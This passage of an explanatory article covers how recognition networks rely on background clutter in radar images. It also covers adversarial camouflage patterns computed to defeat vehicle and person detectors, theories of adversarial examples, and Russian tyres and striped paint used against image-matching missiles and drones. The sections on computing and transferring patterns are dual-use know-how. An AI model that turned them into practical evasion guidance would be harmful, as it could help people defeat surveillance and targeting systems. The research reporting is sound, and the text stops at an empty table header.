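In a study that Shaya summarises, Belloni and colleagues removed the clutter around the vehicles, which cut a trained network's accuracy from 98% to 33%. Masking the target cut it to 27%. Some of that fall may have occurred because the altered images were unfamiliar, since a network that has always seen grass around vehicles may respond unpredictably to an empty region. Geng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Target Recognition in SAR Images by Deep Learning with Training Data Augmentation*, avoided blank regions by replacing the clutter around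 MSTAR vehicles with real clutter, such as roads, trees and car parks, from elsewhere in the same programme. Shaya reports that swapping the test clutter in this way reduced accuracy to between 50% and 60%.

Li and colleagues wanted a single number for each region's contribution. They used the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the vehicle, its shadow and the clutter, and the winnings are the score that the network gives to the correct type of vehicle. The Shapley value of region *i* is

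φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

where *n* is the number of regions, *S* is any set of the other regions, |*S*| is the number of regions in that set and *v*(*S*) is the network's score when only those regions are visible. The sum covers every possible *S*, including the empty one. The second bracket is the amount that region *i* adds to the score. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the chance that exactly the regions in *S* come before *i* when the regions appear one at a time in random order.

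Suppose a network gives these scores to the correct vehicle:

| Visible regions | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Shadow | 1 |
| Clutter | 4 |
| Vehicle | 5 |
| Clutter and shadow | 5 |
| Vehicle and shadow | 7 |
| Vehicle and clutter | 10 |
| All three | 12 |

Clutter adds 4 to the score when it comes first, 5 when it follows only the vehicle, 4 when it follows only the shadow and 5 when it comes last. With three regions, these cases have weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so the clutter's Shapley value is 4.5. The same calculation gives 6 for the vehicle and 1.5 for the shadow. The three values add up to the full score of 12, of which the clutter's share is 37.5%.

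Li and colleagues measured the shares for eight networks trained on MSTAR. Clutter, meaning the ground around the vehicle, accounted for between 27% and 50%, and in four of the networks it contributed more than the vehicle did. The network with the largest clutter share also had the highest test accuracy, so choosing by test accuracy would have selected the network that relied most on clutter. It scored 98.2%, compared with 97.2% for the network with the smallest clutter share.

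In one network, the vehicle itself lowered the correct answer's score for the four types that stood out least from their surroundings. This network at first learned more from the background, since the background clutter's share rose early in training.

The exact percentages depend on choices Li and colleagues made. They filled hidden regions with faint noise, and a different filling would give somewhat different shares. They also took the regions' outlines from computer models of the vehicles, which did not always match the radar image. But clutter had a substantial share in all eight networks, which would be hard to explain by mismatched outlines alone.

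They then randomly varied the clutter's brightness so that its ratio to the vehicle's brightness no longer identified the vehicle type. The clutter's share fell, which suggests that brightness had been one of the cues. The larger networks still relied on clutter, probably through its texture, which the adjustment did not change.

### Forty vehicles in five scenes

Liu and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, built ATRNet-STAR partly to escape this problem. They criticised MSTAR for a "pseudo-correlation between target and background". They used a drone to record vehicles at four depression angles in a city, a factory, a woodland, an area of sandstone and an area of bare soil. The dataset contains about 97,000 images, each in two formats.

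On the standard test, however, Shaya's network still scored 63.3% with the vehicle removed, 25 times the rate of guessing. A likely reason is that Liu and colleagues drew 30% of the pictures at random for testing and left the rest for training. Shaya notes that pictures of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are almost duplicates, so a random draw can put near-copies, ground included, in both sets. Adding scenes does not prevent the shortcut if the same patches of ground appear in both training and testing.

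Shadows may account for a little of the 63.3%. At a depression angle of 15 degrees, a vehicle 2 metres tall casts a radar shadow about 7.5 metres long (2 / tan 15°). The hidden square probably reached only 5 or 6 metres from the vehicle's centre, so part of the shadow would have stayed visible and given some information about the vehicle's shape. But only 23% of the test pictures were taken at that angle, and shadows shorten quickly at steeper angles.

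Another test by Liu and colleagues does use different ground for training and testing. The networks are trained on sandstone and bare soil, then tested on the same 40 types of vehicle in the city, factory and woodland scenes. Shaya's network correctly identified 96.8% of vehicles in held-back pictures from the training scenes, but only 22.8% in the new scenes. Hiding the background raised accuracy in the new scenes to 30.8%, with a gain in each of the three. A network trained on the background alone scored 75.6% on the training scenes and 6.9% on the new ones.

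The 8-point gain is the clearest evidence that the full-image network was using the ground, because removing something a network doesn't use should not improve its accuracy. But the background was only part of the problem, since accuracy with the background hidden still fell from 94.7% in the training scenes to 30.8% in the new ones. Liu and colleagues found that buildings and roadside trees could block the radar's view of a vehicle, and that echoes from nearby trees could overlap with the vehicle's own. Hiding everything outside a square cannot undo either effect. The square also contained much ground, since the typical vehicle filled only about a third of it.

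None of the ten networks that Liu and colleagues tested did well in the new scenes. The best scored 33.6%, and its training included marking the vehicle's outline, one of several methods meant to suppress the background.

### More radar images, same shortcut

ConvNeXt-Small had learned from photographs before Shaya trained it on radar images, so it may have been poor at picking out what matters in them. SARATR-X is a *foundation model*, a network that developers train on a large general collection for others to adapt to particular tasks. Its developers hid parts of about 180,000 radar images and trained it to fill in the gaps, so one might expect it to focus more on vehicles.

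Shaya repeated the tests with SARATR-X and found the opposite. With the vehicle removed, it scored 79.2% on MSTAR and 67.5% on ATRNet-STAR, 6 and 4 points higher than ConvNeXt-Small. The two networks scored almost the same on full images, so the usual benchmark score did not reveal this difference. Shaya suggests that filling in gaps may have taught SARATR-X a lot about the texture of terrain, but did not test this.

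The background-only scores show that SARATR-X can extract more from the ground, but not that it relies on the ground more when a vehicle is present. The new scenes offer a more direct comparison. Hiding the background there raised SARATR-X's accuracy from 16.8% to 26.1%, a gain of 9 points, compared with 8 for ConvNeXt-Small. The gains are too similar to rank the two networks, but they show that training on radar images had not eliminated reliance on the background. Shaya tested only one foundation model, with one way of adapting it.

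### The viewing angle as a clue

Things other than the vehicle and the ground can also become clues to the vehicle's type. Shaya also trained networks on ATRNet-STAR pictures from some depression angles and tested them on others, always with the same total number of training pictures. The networks averaged about 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, about 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Spreading the training pictures over more angles did not help.

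An army's library of reference images is likely to be uneven, with some vehicles recorded from many angles and others from few. Shaya imitated this by training networks on all 40 types at 15 degrees and on only 30 of them at 60 degrees, then testing at 60 degrees. The networks recognised the ten missing types 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% when no type had training pictures from 60 degrees, so adding correct, relevant pictures of other vehicles made the networks worse at recognising these ten.

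The networks labelled nearly 90% of the pictures of missing vehicles as one of the 30 types they had seen at that angle, compared with 75% expected from random guessing. Shaya interprets this to mean that the networks had come to treat the look of a steep view as a sign that the vehicle was one of the 30. The networks did well on those types, at 68.6%, so a user might have trusted them at the same angle where gaps in the library were causing errors. The angle of a radar picture is always known, and Shaya proposes that software refer a picture to an analyst when a candidate vehicle has no reference images from a similar angle.

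### What a deceiver could infer

If a recognition system relies on the ground around a vehicle, an unaltered vehicle can evade it. Moving a launcher from grass to a factory yard might make the system misidentify it. The deceiver would not need to know what the network had learned, because almost any unfamiliar scene badly impaired recognition in Shaya's tests.

Causing a particular mistake would be much harder. To make a tank pass for a truck, the deceiver would have to know what kind of ground the system associated with trucks, which depends on training images an army would keep secret. Some simulated attacks try to cause more predictable errors by placing radar reflectors around a vehicle.

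The benchmarks provide much less evidence about decoys. Their classification tests require the network to assign every picture to one of the known types, with no option for "no vehicle here". A network that names a vehicle from bare ground in such a test would therefore not necessarily raise a false alarm over an empty field. MSTAR contains a decoy object, but Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf found that the vast majority of studies leave it out.

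A German Aerospace Center record of a conference paper, *Investigation of the influence of camouflage on the ATR performance* (2005), describes a rare test of both camouflage and a decoy against radar recognition. Camouflage had a marked effect, which depended on how much of the area around the target it covered. A decoy designed to fool cameras and infrared sensors did not deceive the system, presumably because it lacked the radar features of the real target.

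All of these results come from research benchmarks, and no comparable public test of a fielded system is known. A military system may have been trained on far more varied images than MSTAR contains. It may also work in stages, like the Lincoln Laboratory design, which picks out bright objects before trying to identify them. That could reduce the influence of the surrounding ground. A buyer could check how much a system relies on the ground by asking for background-only and target-only scores, which Shaya estimates would take two extra training runs per test.

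## Camouflage computed to defeat recognition networks

A recognition network may miss a vehicle on unfamiliar ground even if the crew does nothing to hide it. An *adversarial pattern* is a texture computed to cause such a failure deliberately, then printed on clothing or applied to a vehicle. This camouflage may not make the target any harder for a person to see.

In simulation, some of these patterns have almost eliminated detection. They do worse on physical models and against detectors their designers did not use, and the most recent vehicle tests have not gone beyond scale models.

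### Searching for a texture

When developers train a detector, they keep the images fixed and adjust the network's parameters. To compute a pattern, a designer keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the texture until the detector's score for the target falls. This is fairly easy for a single image, but a real vehicle turns, moves away and drives into shadow. Designers therefore look for the texture with the lowest average score over many conditions:

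*T*\* = arg min over *T* of E[ *s*( *F*( *I*(*T*, *c*) ) ) ]

*T* is a texture and *c* is one set of viewing conditions (angle, distance and lighting). *I*(*T*, *c*) is the image of the object with that texture under those conditions, usually produced by rendering software. *F* is the detector, and *s* is the confidence with which it reports the target. E is the average over all the conditions the designer expects, and "arg min" selects *T*\*, the texture that makes this average smallest.

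Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, point out that a low average can hide failures. Suppose one pattern gives a score of 0.05 from nine directions and 0.95 from a tenth, while another gives 0.2 from all ten. The first has the lower average, 0.14, but a drone approaching from the tenth direction will detect the vehicle. Lou and colleagues therefore gave extra weight to the conditions in which the detector still succeeded.

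The designer normally needs the detector's parameters to work out how a change in the texture affects the score. Researchers call an attack with this full access *white-box*. A designer without access can compute the pattern against a different detector and hope it also works on the real one. This is a *black-box* attack, and researchers say the pattern *transfers* if it succeeds.

### Two digital tests: 2022 and 2024

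Van Etten (2022), in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, asked whether a pattern might reveal the vehicle it was meant to hide. He trained a detector to find buses, cars, trucks and vans in drone photographs, computed 24 patches to fool it and pasted them digitally onto the vehicles. He measured the results with the F1 score, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of detections that are correct and *R* is the share of real targets that the detector finds. The patches lowered the average F1 from 0.55 to 0.38.

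Van Etten then trained a second detector to look for the patches. It scored 0.68, so the patches were easier to find than the bare vehicles had been. This comparison slightly favours the patch detector, because the vehicle detector also had to identify the type of vehicle. Large, opaque patches hid vehicles best but were also the easiest to find. The patch detector scored only 0.13 and 0.12 on two black-and-white patches, which Van Etten suspects looked too different from the ten patches in its training set.

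In *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (2024), van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf of the Dutch organisation TNO tested an attack on recordings of seven military and two civilian vehicles, made from 1,000 to 4,500 metres away. They added a faint pattern to the whole camera image rather than to the vehicles, changing the brightness of each pixel by at most about 3% of the full range. A real attacker would need the detector's parameters to compute the pattern and access to the camera feed to apply it, so the test is weak evidence about whether painting a vehicle would defeat a detector.

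Under those conditions, an overlay computed only from vehicles at 1,500 metres lowered the detector's mean average precision at the other distances from 0.55 to 0.07. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect, so the pattern's structure caused the drop. Overlays computed from two of the vehicles also worked on the other seven, reducing mean average precision by 97% in daytime infrared, 87% in night-time infrared and 75% in visible light.

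When van Lier and colleagues applied an overlay to images from a different sensor or time of day, the reduction was only 2% to 42%. They had trained a separate detector for each kind of recording, so they probably tested the overlay on a different network as well as different images.

### Cars in simulators and on scale models

Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, covered a simulated Audi with a pattern computed against YOLOv3, a detector from 2018. They tested it in a driving simulator from all sides, at viewing angles from ground level to 60 degrees above the horizontal. YOLOv3's average precision fell from 90% to 2%. The pattern also worked against five other detectors, which scored 90% to 98% on the plain car and 6% to 28% on the patterned one.

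The pattern was least effective at ground level, where YOLOv3 still scored 12.5%. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the tyres, which the pattern did not cover. They also printed the pattern and applied it to a 1:24 scale model, where it was less effective than in the simulator.

Lou and colleagues compared their pattern with earlier ones in simulation and on a 1:24 model car. They took about 1,200 photographs of each pattern on the model from 20 to 50 centimetres away, equivalent to about 5 to 12 metres from a real car. The table shows the average precision of YOLOv3, the detector they had computed their pattern to defeat.

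| Pattern on the car | Simulation | Photographs of the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% |
| R-PGA (Lou and colleagues) | 2% | 28% |
| GRAC | 11% | 63% |
| RAUCA-E2E | 12% | 35% |
| GCAC | 15% | 56% |
| DTA | 19% | 83% |
| ACTIVE | 35% | 33% |

The simulation poorly predicted how the patterns would rank on the model. ACTIVE was the weakest pattern in simulation but the second strongest in the photographs, while DTA lost nearly all of its effect. Lighting also affected the results. With the GCAC pattern on the model, the detector scored 23% in normal light and 82% in low light.

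Transfer between models was also uneven. In simulation, Lou and colleagues' pattern reduced the scores of five unseen detectors to between 2% and 25%. It was much less effective against two foundation models, lowering DINO's score from 90% to 74% and GLIP's from 94% to 67%.

Other newer models have proved easier to fool. In *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026), Fang, Gong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, the US Army Research Laboratory and Florida State University used an image generator to repaint vehicles in photographs. They made each vehicle resemble either its immediate surroundings or something common in that type of scene, such as trees. They computed the changes to defeat one detector, then showed aerial photographs to multimodal language models and asked whether a vehicle was present. The models' accuracy fell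 from 96% to about 11%.

That result is hard to apply to a real vehicle. The method edits a single photograph and does not model the vehicle's shape or its appearance from other angles, so a crew could not just paint the result on. Some of the effect may also be ordinary camouflage, since the vehicles took on the colours of their surroundings. Fang and colleagues also projected edited images onto 3D-printed models and photographed them with a phone. The detector's confidence clearly fell, but the projected pattern had to be made for that particular view.

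### Clothing

A pattern on clothing has to work while the fabric bends and the wearer changes posture. In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) computed such a pattern for people watched by drones, using only the colours of military camouflage. In digital tests, Faster R-CNN, the detector they had computed it against, missed 93% of the people. When they left out the step that varied a person's apparent size, it missed 59%.

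Seven other detectors missed between 40% and 96% of the people. But when Yan and colleagues computed the pattern against YOLOv8 instead, YOLOv8 missed 67%, and YOLOv9, from the same family of detectors, missed only 14%. The detector used to compute a pattern can therefore greatly affect how well the pattern works against others.

Yan and colleagues also tested the Faster R-CNN pattern at full size. They printed it on a long-sleeved T-shirt and trousers and used a drone to film someone wearing them outdoors in different poses and at different distances. They report that the pattern remained effective against several detectors. They measured the share of video frames in which a detector missed the person. That share would include any frames in which the detector would have missed the same person in ordinary clothes.

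*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, describes a digital test with a better control. The researchers fixed the colours of a military-style splinter pattern and let the computer change only the arrangement of the patches. On rendered people wearing random arrangements of the same colours, a detector's average precision was between 0.59 and 0.70. With the computed arrangements it was between 0.26 and 0.29, so the colours alone cannot explain the drop. The patterns also worked against other versions of YOLO, but replacing the colours with another camouflage palette removed most of the effect.

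### Radar reflectors

Paint does not work the same way against radar, so researchers have studied reflectors placed on and around a vehicle, which add bright spots to the radar image. In *SAIPAS*, Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) used a computer to search for arrangements that would make a network misidentify the vehicles in the MSTAR images. They did not assume, as earlier researchers had, that the deceiver knew the direction the radar would view the vehicle from.

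In simulation, the computed arrangements fooled the network on 69.1% of the images it had previously identified correctly. Random arrangements visible from just as many directions fooled it on 7.4%, so the extra bright spots alone were not enough. When the deceiver knew the radar's direction exactly, the rate for computed arrangements rose to 99.2%. Arrangements computed against one network sometimes fooled another, but most did worse than those computed against the network under attack.

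Networks trained on MSTAR often rely on the ground around the vehicle, and reflectors near the vehicle may work partly by disrupting that cue. Lemeire and colleagues did not test this. Their simulation also left out radar shadows and echoes that bounce between the reflectors and the vehicle, and it assumed the deceiver could place every reflector precisely. If the vehicle moved, the deceiver would have to set up the reflectors again.

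Lemeire and colleagues found no published physical demonstration of such an attack on radar recognition, and no later one is publicly known. The German Aerospace Center's older test used camouflage and a decoy, but neither had been computed to defeat a particular network.

### Features that predict the class but break easily

A texture can make a detector miss a car while leaving the car's shape intact, and the reason is not obvious. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) studied *adversarial examples*, images with alterations too slight for a person to notice. It proposed that networks learn features that do predict the correct answer but that a small change to the image can reverse.

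Suppose a network sorts images into two classes, with the label *y* equal to +1 for one and −1 for the other. A feature *f* is a number calculated from the image *x*, scaled so that its average over all images is zero. The feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

E[ *y* · *f*(*x*) ] > 0

It is robustly useful if this remains true after an opponent makes the most damaging change δ from a permitted set of small changes:

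E[ min over δ of *y* · *f*(*x* + δ) ] > 0

A *non-robust feature* meets the first condition but not the second. For example, suppose that on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, each of 100 pixels is on average 0.02 brighter than normal in images of tanks and 0.02 darker in images of trucks. Each pixel also varies independently, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A single pixel identifies the vehicle only 58% of the time. The average of all 100 pixels has a standard deviation of only 0.01 and identifies the vehicle about 98% of the time. If an opponent darkens every pixel in the tank images by 0.04, which is less than one pixel's standard deviation, a network that relies on this average will recognise only about 2% of the tanks.

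Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by slightly altering ordinary photographs so that a trained network misclassified each one. They then relabelled each photograph with that wrong class, so one that still looked like a cat might be labelled "dog". A new network trained only on these photographs did well on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. The faint alterations must therefore have contained something that real photographs of dogs also contain.

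Networks trained on similar images are likely to learn similar non-robust features, which may explain why patterns transfer from one network to another. If reliance on these features is the main reason the patterns work, collecting more images of the same kind will not solve the problem, because the features predict the class in those images too.

### Objections and later evidence

Other researchers had blamed adversarial examples on overfitting to limited training data, the large number of pixels in an image, or the nearly linear way parts of a network respond to their input. The relabelling experiment counts against overfitting as the whole explanation, because chance patterns in one training set would not help a network classify new photographs. But Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that could teach a new network nothing useful about ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues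 accepted that non-robust features might not be the only cause.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, tried to measure how common each kind is. They attacked one network and checked whether the altered images also changed the output of four others, which differed only in their random starting values. If the other networks' output changed, the alteration probably used a feature that all the networks had learned. If not, it exploited a flaw specific to the attacked network, which Crawford and colleagues call an *adversarial bug*. Many of the weakest alterations exploited bugs, while most of the stronger ones used shared features.

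Crawford and colleagues then flipped, cropped and rotated the altered images and changed their colours. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong classification 95% of the time, while 86% of the examples designed not to transfer went back to the correct one. They used only small photographs and images of house numbers, but the result suggests that a pattern on a vehicle would need to rely mostly on shared features, because it has to survive changes of view and work on unfamiliar detectors.

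Part of the dispute is about evaluation. Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set intended to contain only robust features, and reported that ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust network. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this and attacked the network with stronger alterations, it was right 2.0% of the time, compared with 61.6% for one trained on adversarial examples. They concluded that the supposedly robust set still contained non-robust features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are truly useful, arguing that if they were, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone.

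A newer explanation concerns how networks store features. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call *superposition*, but the features then overlap. If three features are stored as directions on a flat sheet, 120 degrees apart, increasing one by 1 lowers the reading of each of the others by 0.5. An opponent can therefore cancel the feature for "vehicle" by adding equal amounts of the other two. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) showed in small artificial networks that this overlap is enough to make a network vulnerable. Networks trained on similar data developed similar overlaps, which would also explain why attacks transfer between networks.

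The two accounts may be compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) used artificial data in which the robust features were known. Networks trained on adversarial examples dropped exactly the non-robust features, so they had fewer features to store and those features overlapped less. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition might be the primary cause of adversarial examples in real networks, but acknowledge that no explanation is widely accepted.

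### On a battlefield

The enemy's detector is the greatest uncertainty for an army that wants to use such a pattern. Tests on "unseen" detectors often make transfer look easier than it would be in war. In the vehicle tests by Liang and Lou and their colleagues, the conventional detectors had different designs but were all trained on the same COCO photographs. If transfer depends on shared features, that common training would make it easier. An enemy's detector may be trained on secret military images, and the army would get little feedback on whether its pattern was working.

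Van Lier and colleagues list ways an attacker might get the detector itself, including theft, an insider and captured equipment. The attacker might not need these if the enemy used an open-source model. But the enemy could change the software, probably much faster than an army could repaint its vehicles, or train a second detector to look for the pattern, as Van Etten did.

Dirt and fading could weaken a pattern whose effect depends on its exact colours. None of these studies reports a test with mud. In the Fraunhofer test, changing a single colour slightly weakened the effect far less than replacing the whole palette, so a little fading might be tolerable, but mud would change many colours at once and cover parts of the pattern. On a military vehicle, wheels, tracks and equipment would also remain exposed, as the tyres did in Liang and colleagues' simulation.

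The vehicle patterns have worked at 5 to 20 metres in simulation. With the same lens, a car at 1,000 metres is a hundredth as wide in the image as it is at 10 metres, and the details of the pattern blur together. A zoom lens can restore them. Detectors are also worse at finding small objects, so a vehicle may go undetected at long range even without a pattern. The TNO test at 1,000 metres and beyond avoided this blurring because its overlay did not shrink with the vehicle.

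A colour pattern would probably do little against a thermal camera. The Fraunhofer paper cites an earlier project that made insulating clothing to fool thermal detectors, but a vehicle facing both colour and thermal cameras would need a pattern that worked against both.

Human viewers limit the designer's choices further. A bright patch that defeats a drone's software may attract its pilot's attention, so Yan and colleagues and the Fraunhofer team kept to camouflage colours. Fang and colleagues asked people which of three methods best matched the vehicle to its surroundings. Their own method won 53% or 85% of the time, depending on what the vehicle was meant to resemble, but this does not show that people would overlook the vehicle.

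A computed pattern is therefore most likely to work against a drone that flies close, uses only a colour camera and runs a known model with no pilot watching. Crews who paint stripes on their trucks by hand may be hoping for a similar effect, but they don't compute the pattern against any detector.

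## Tyres on bombers and stripes on trucks

An army needs some knowledge of the enemy's detector to compute a camouflage pattern. Russian forces have twice tried something simpler, laying old tyres on parked bombers from August 2023 and painting bold stripes on trucks from May 2026. Both times, outside observers concluded that the Russians were trying to defeat machine recognition.

### Tyres at Engels-2

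The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* describes satellite pictures of Engels-2, an air base about 480 kilometres from Ukraine. At least five Tu-95 and three Tu-160 bombers had tyres along the top of the fuselage, and some of the Tu-95s had them on the wings too.

The tyres appeared just after Ukraine announced that it had adapted its Neptune anti-ship missile to hit targets on land. A Ukrainian official told The War Zone that satellite navigation guides the missile to the target area, where an infrared camera searches for something that matches a stored image. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a study by the Molfar Intelligence Institute and the Ukrainian news site AIN, notes that American Tomahawk missiles were already comparing camera views with stored pictures of the ground in the 1980s.

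A simple way to score such a match is the correlation between the two pictures:

*r* = Σ (*aᵢ* − *ā*)(*bᵢ* − *b̄*) / √[ Σ (*aᵢ* − *ā*)² × Σ (*bᵢ* − *b̄*)² ]

Here *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the brightness of pixel *i* in the stored image and in the camera's view, and *ā* and *b̄* are their averages. Identical patterns give a score of 1 and unrelated patterns give about 0. The software slides the stored image across the view, calculates *r* at each position and accepts the best position if its score exceeds a threshold. It also has to allow for differences in size and angle.

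The formula cancels out differences in overall brightness and contrast, so an aircraft that is evenly warmer than the one in the stored image would still match if it stood out from the ground in the same way. To spoil the match, a deceiver has to change the pattern. Suppose the stored image has 100 pixels, of which 50 show a bright aircraft and 50 show dark ground. If tyres make 10 of the aircraft pixels as dark as the ground, *r* falls from 1 to 0.82. If they darken 25 pixels, it falls to 0.58. A seeker with a threshold of 0.7 would accept the first aircraft and reject the second.

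Rubber and painted metal warm up and cool down at different rates, so tyres could plausibly produce such patches in an infrared image. The Neptune's scoring method is not public. According to The War Zone, missiles of this kind generally abort the attack if they find no match, so even a partial disguise might save the aircraft. Ukraine could respond by storing an image of a bomber with tyres on it, but ground crews could then move the tyres.

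The rival explanation is that the tyres were makeshift armour against drones and fragments. The War Zone doubted this because crude drones had repeatedly attacked Engels-2 before any tyres appeared. Tyres would also feed a fire started by a small drone. Ground crews have to remove them before every flight, which is inconvenient whatever their purpose.

The timing is weaker evidence for the image-matching explanation than it first seems. The land-attack Neptune had a claimed range of about 400 kilometres, so it could not have reached Engels-2 without modification. Ukraine's British and French cruise missiles had similar seekers, but Ukraine was not allowed to fire them into Russia. The Russians may have been preparing for a longer-range Neptune, or hoped the tyres would help in both ways.

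Researchers had already considered disguising parked aircraft from software. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020) points out that nets are a slow way to hide something as large as a plane, and proposes a computed pattern that covers only part of the plane or lies beside it. The tyres also cover only part of the plane, but nothing suggests that anyone computed where to put them.

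### What Schuyler Moore said

A year later, The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) reported that Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, had confirmed the purpose of the tyres. Central Command directs American forces in the Middle East. Moore was speaking at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington.

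Moore said less than that, according to the transcript, CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024). She gave a "classic unclassified example" of a model looking for a plane in an overhead picture. "If you put tires on top of the wings", she said, "a lot of computer-vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane."

In that passage Moore did not mention Russia or explain why anyone would put tyres on a plane. The moderator had just brought up Russian tactics in Ukraine, so Moore was probably thinking of the bombers. But she was describing an effect on software, and a crew that laid out tyres as armour might produce the same effect by accident. She also gave no test results. The War Zone had originally proposed the image-matching explanation, so it had a stake in seeing it confirmed. Its reporter also added "with the tires" in brackets to another of Moore's sentences,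 about an adversary changing its appearance.

A guess about Russian warships also came to be reported as fact. In 2023 the Black Sea Fleet painted large parts of some ships dark, around the time Ukraine began using the British Storm Shadow missile. The War Zone wrote that this was "very likely" an attempt to break up the ships' outlines with paint that suppresses infrared. Three years later, it stated the purpose without the qualification, though no new evidence had appeared.

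In the best-known attack on the bombers, on 1 June 2025, Ukraine struck several Russian air bases with small drones smuggled close by in lorries. Footage from Ukraine's security service showed drones reaching bombers that had tyres on their wings. Pilots reportedly steered the drones by video link, with software taking over if the signal failed. The tyres did not stop these piloted drones, but a person can easily recognise a bomber under a few tyres, so the raid does not show whether they would have confused an image-matching missile. No public test of tyres against such a missile's seeker has appeared.

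### Striped trucks

Photographs of striped Russian trucks began to circulate in late May 2026. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes two patterns, one of fairly straight lines and one of leaf-like swirls. The paint even covers the wheels and tyres, which some computed patterns leave exposed.

The purpose of the stripes is clearer than that of the tyres, because Russian military bloggers explained the stripes when they posted the photographs. These bloggers support the army but do not speak for it. *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026), a France 24 article republished by Modern Ghana, reports that one blogger called the paint an attempt to confuse the guidance of enemy drones and another named the American-made Hornet drone.

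Many commentators compared the trucks with the "dazzle" ships of the First World War. The British artist Norman Wilkinson devised dazzle paint in 1917 to make it harder for submarine crews to aim. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University, told France 24 that the crews estimated a ship's speed and heading from cues such as the height of its masts and the angle of its bow. The paint distorted those estimates but left the ship easy to see. Stripes on a truck are instead meant to lower the score that a recognition network gives it.

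### What the Hornet's software does

The Hornet is a small propeller-driven drone that carries an explosive charge and destroys itself when it attacks. Ukraine uses it against trucks far behind the front. Forces News reports that it navigates by comparing the terrain below with stored maps, so it does not need satellite signals.

According to Shumlianskyi's *American Hornet* (2026), when the drone reaches a road, its software picks out objects in the camera image and shows the operator what type each one appears to be. The operator chooses one, and the drone can then complete its dive without further instructions, even if the target carries a jammer. The manufacturer, Perennial Autonomy, discloses little, so Shumlianskyi relied on press reports and Russian studies of wreckage.

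Sources disagree on whether a person always makes the choice. A spokesperson for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology programme, told the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL that strikes are "always authorized by a human". George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, says the Hornet can select a truck even without a link to its pilot. He adds that AI's precise role is unclear, and the manufacturer declined to explain it to France 24, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026).

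The statistics do not show whether the software proposes targets or chooses them. Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, cites a defence source who said that Ukraine had used that many in three months, most of them with AI guidance and targeting. "AI targeting" could mean either. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, runs the Radionavigation Laboratory, which took a more cautious view in July. Its *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) states that remote operators still fly the drones.

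Dmitry Kuzyakin, who heads a Russian drone-design centre, told state media in July that the Hornet's makers had left the choice of target entirely to software that might hit a bus full of children (Фещук (2026), in *Эксперт объяснил принцип наведения американских дронов Hornet*). In October he said that the drone had no "smart AI", only preset algorithms for navigation and recognition (Lenta.ru (2026), in *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли*). The two statements are compatible, since even a trained network normally stays fixed during a flight. But Kuzyakin works for the Russian side and has reason both to condemn the drone and to belittle it.

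The answer matters because stripes can affect only some of these steps. They might stop the software from pointing out a truck during the search, which Newdick thinks is the most likely aim. They would do little once an operator had chosen the truck, and their strong contrast might even make the truck easier for the software to follow.

An invented example shows how much depends on the operator. Suppose the software points out only 30% of striped trucks. If an operator who watches closely notices 60% of the trucks it misses, together they find 72%. If the operator is supervising several drones and notices only 10% of those trucks, together they find 37%. The paint would therefore be most useful when one person oversees many drones, which is the arrangement that makes the Hornet attractive.

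### For and against the paint

Humphreys told RFE/RL that the paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution", meaning that they no longer look like the images in the training data. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, agreed that unfamiliar patterns would certainly affect a detector. He added that developers have reason to keep a military detector narrow, so that one trained on army buses does not also detect school buses. But a narrow detector is easier to evade by repainting a vehicle. Neither Humphreys nor De Cubber had tested the Hornet's software.

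Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), at the Dutch research organisation TNO, made the closest measured comparison in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*. They trained a detector on 360 photographs of military vehicles without camouflage, then tested it on real photographs of vehicles under foliage, netting or multi-spectral camouflage, a covering that changes the surface's appearance but mostly leaves the shape visible. They then altered copies of the training photographs, by laying black bars across them or using an image generator to add camouflage, and trained the detector again. The table shows the detector's mean average precision.

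| Training images | No camouflage | Foliage | Netting | Multi-spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
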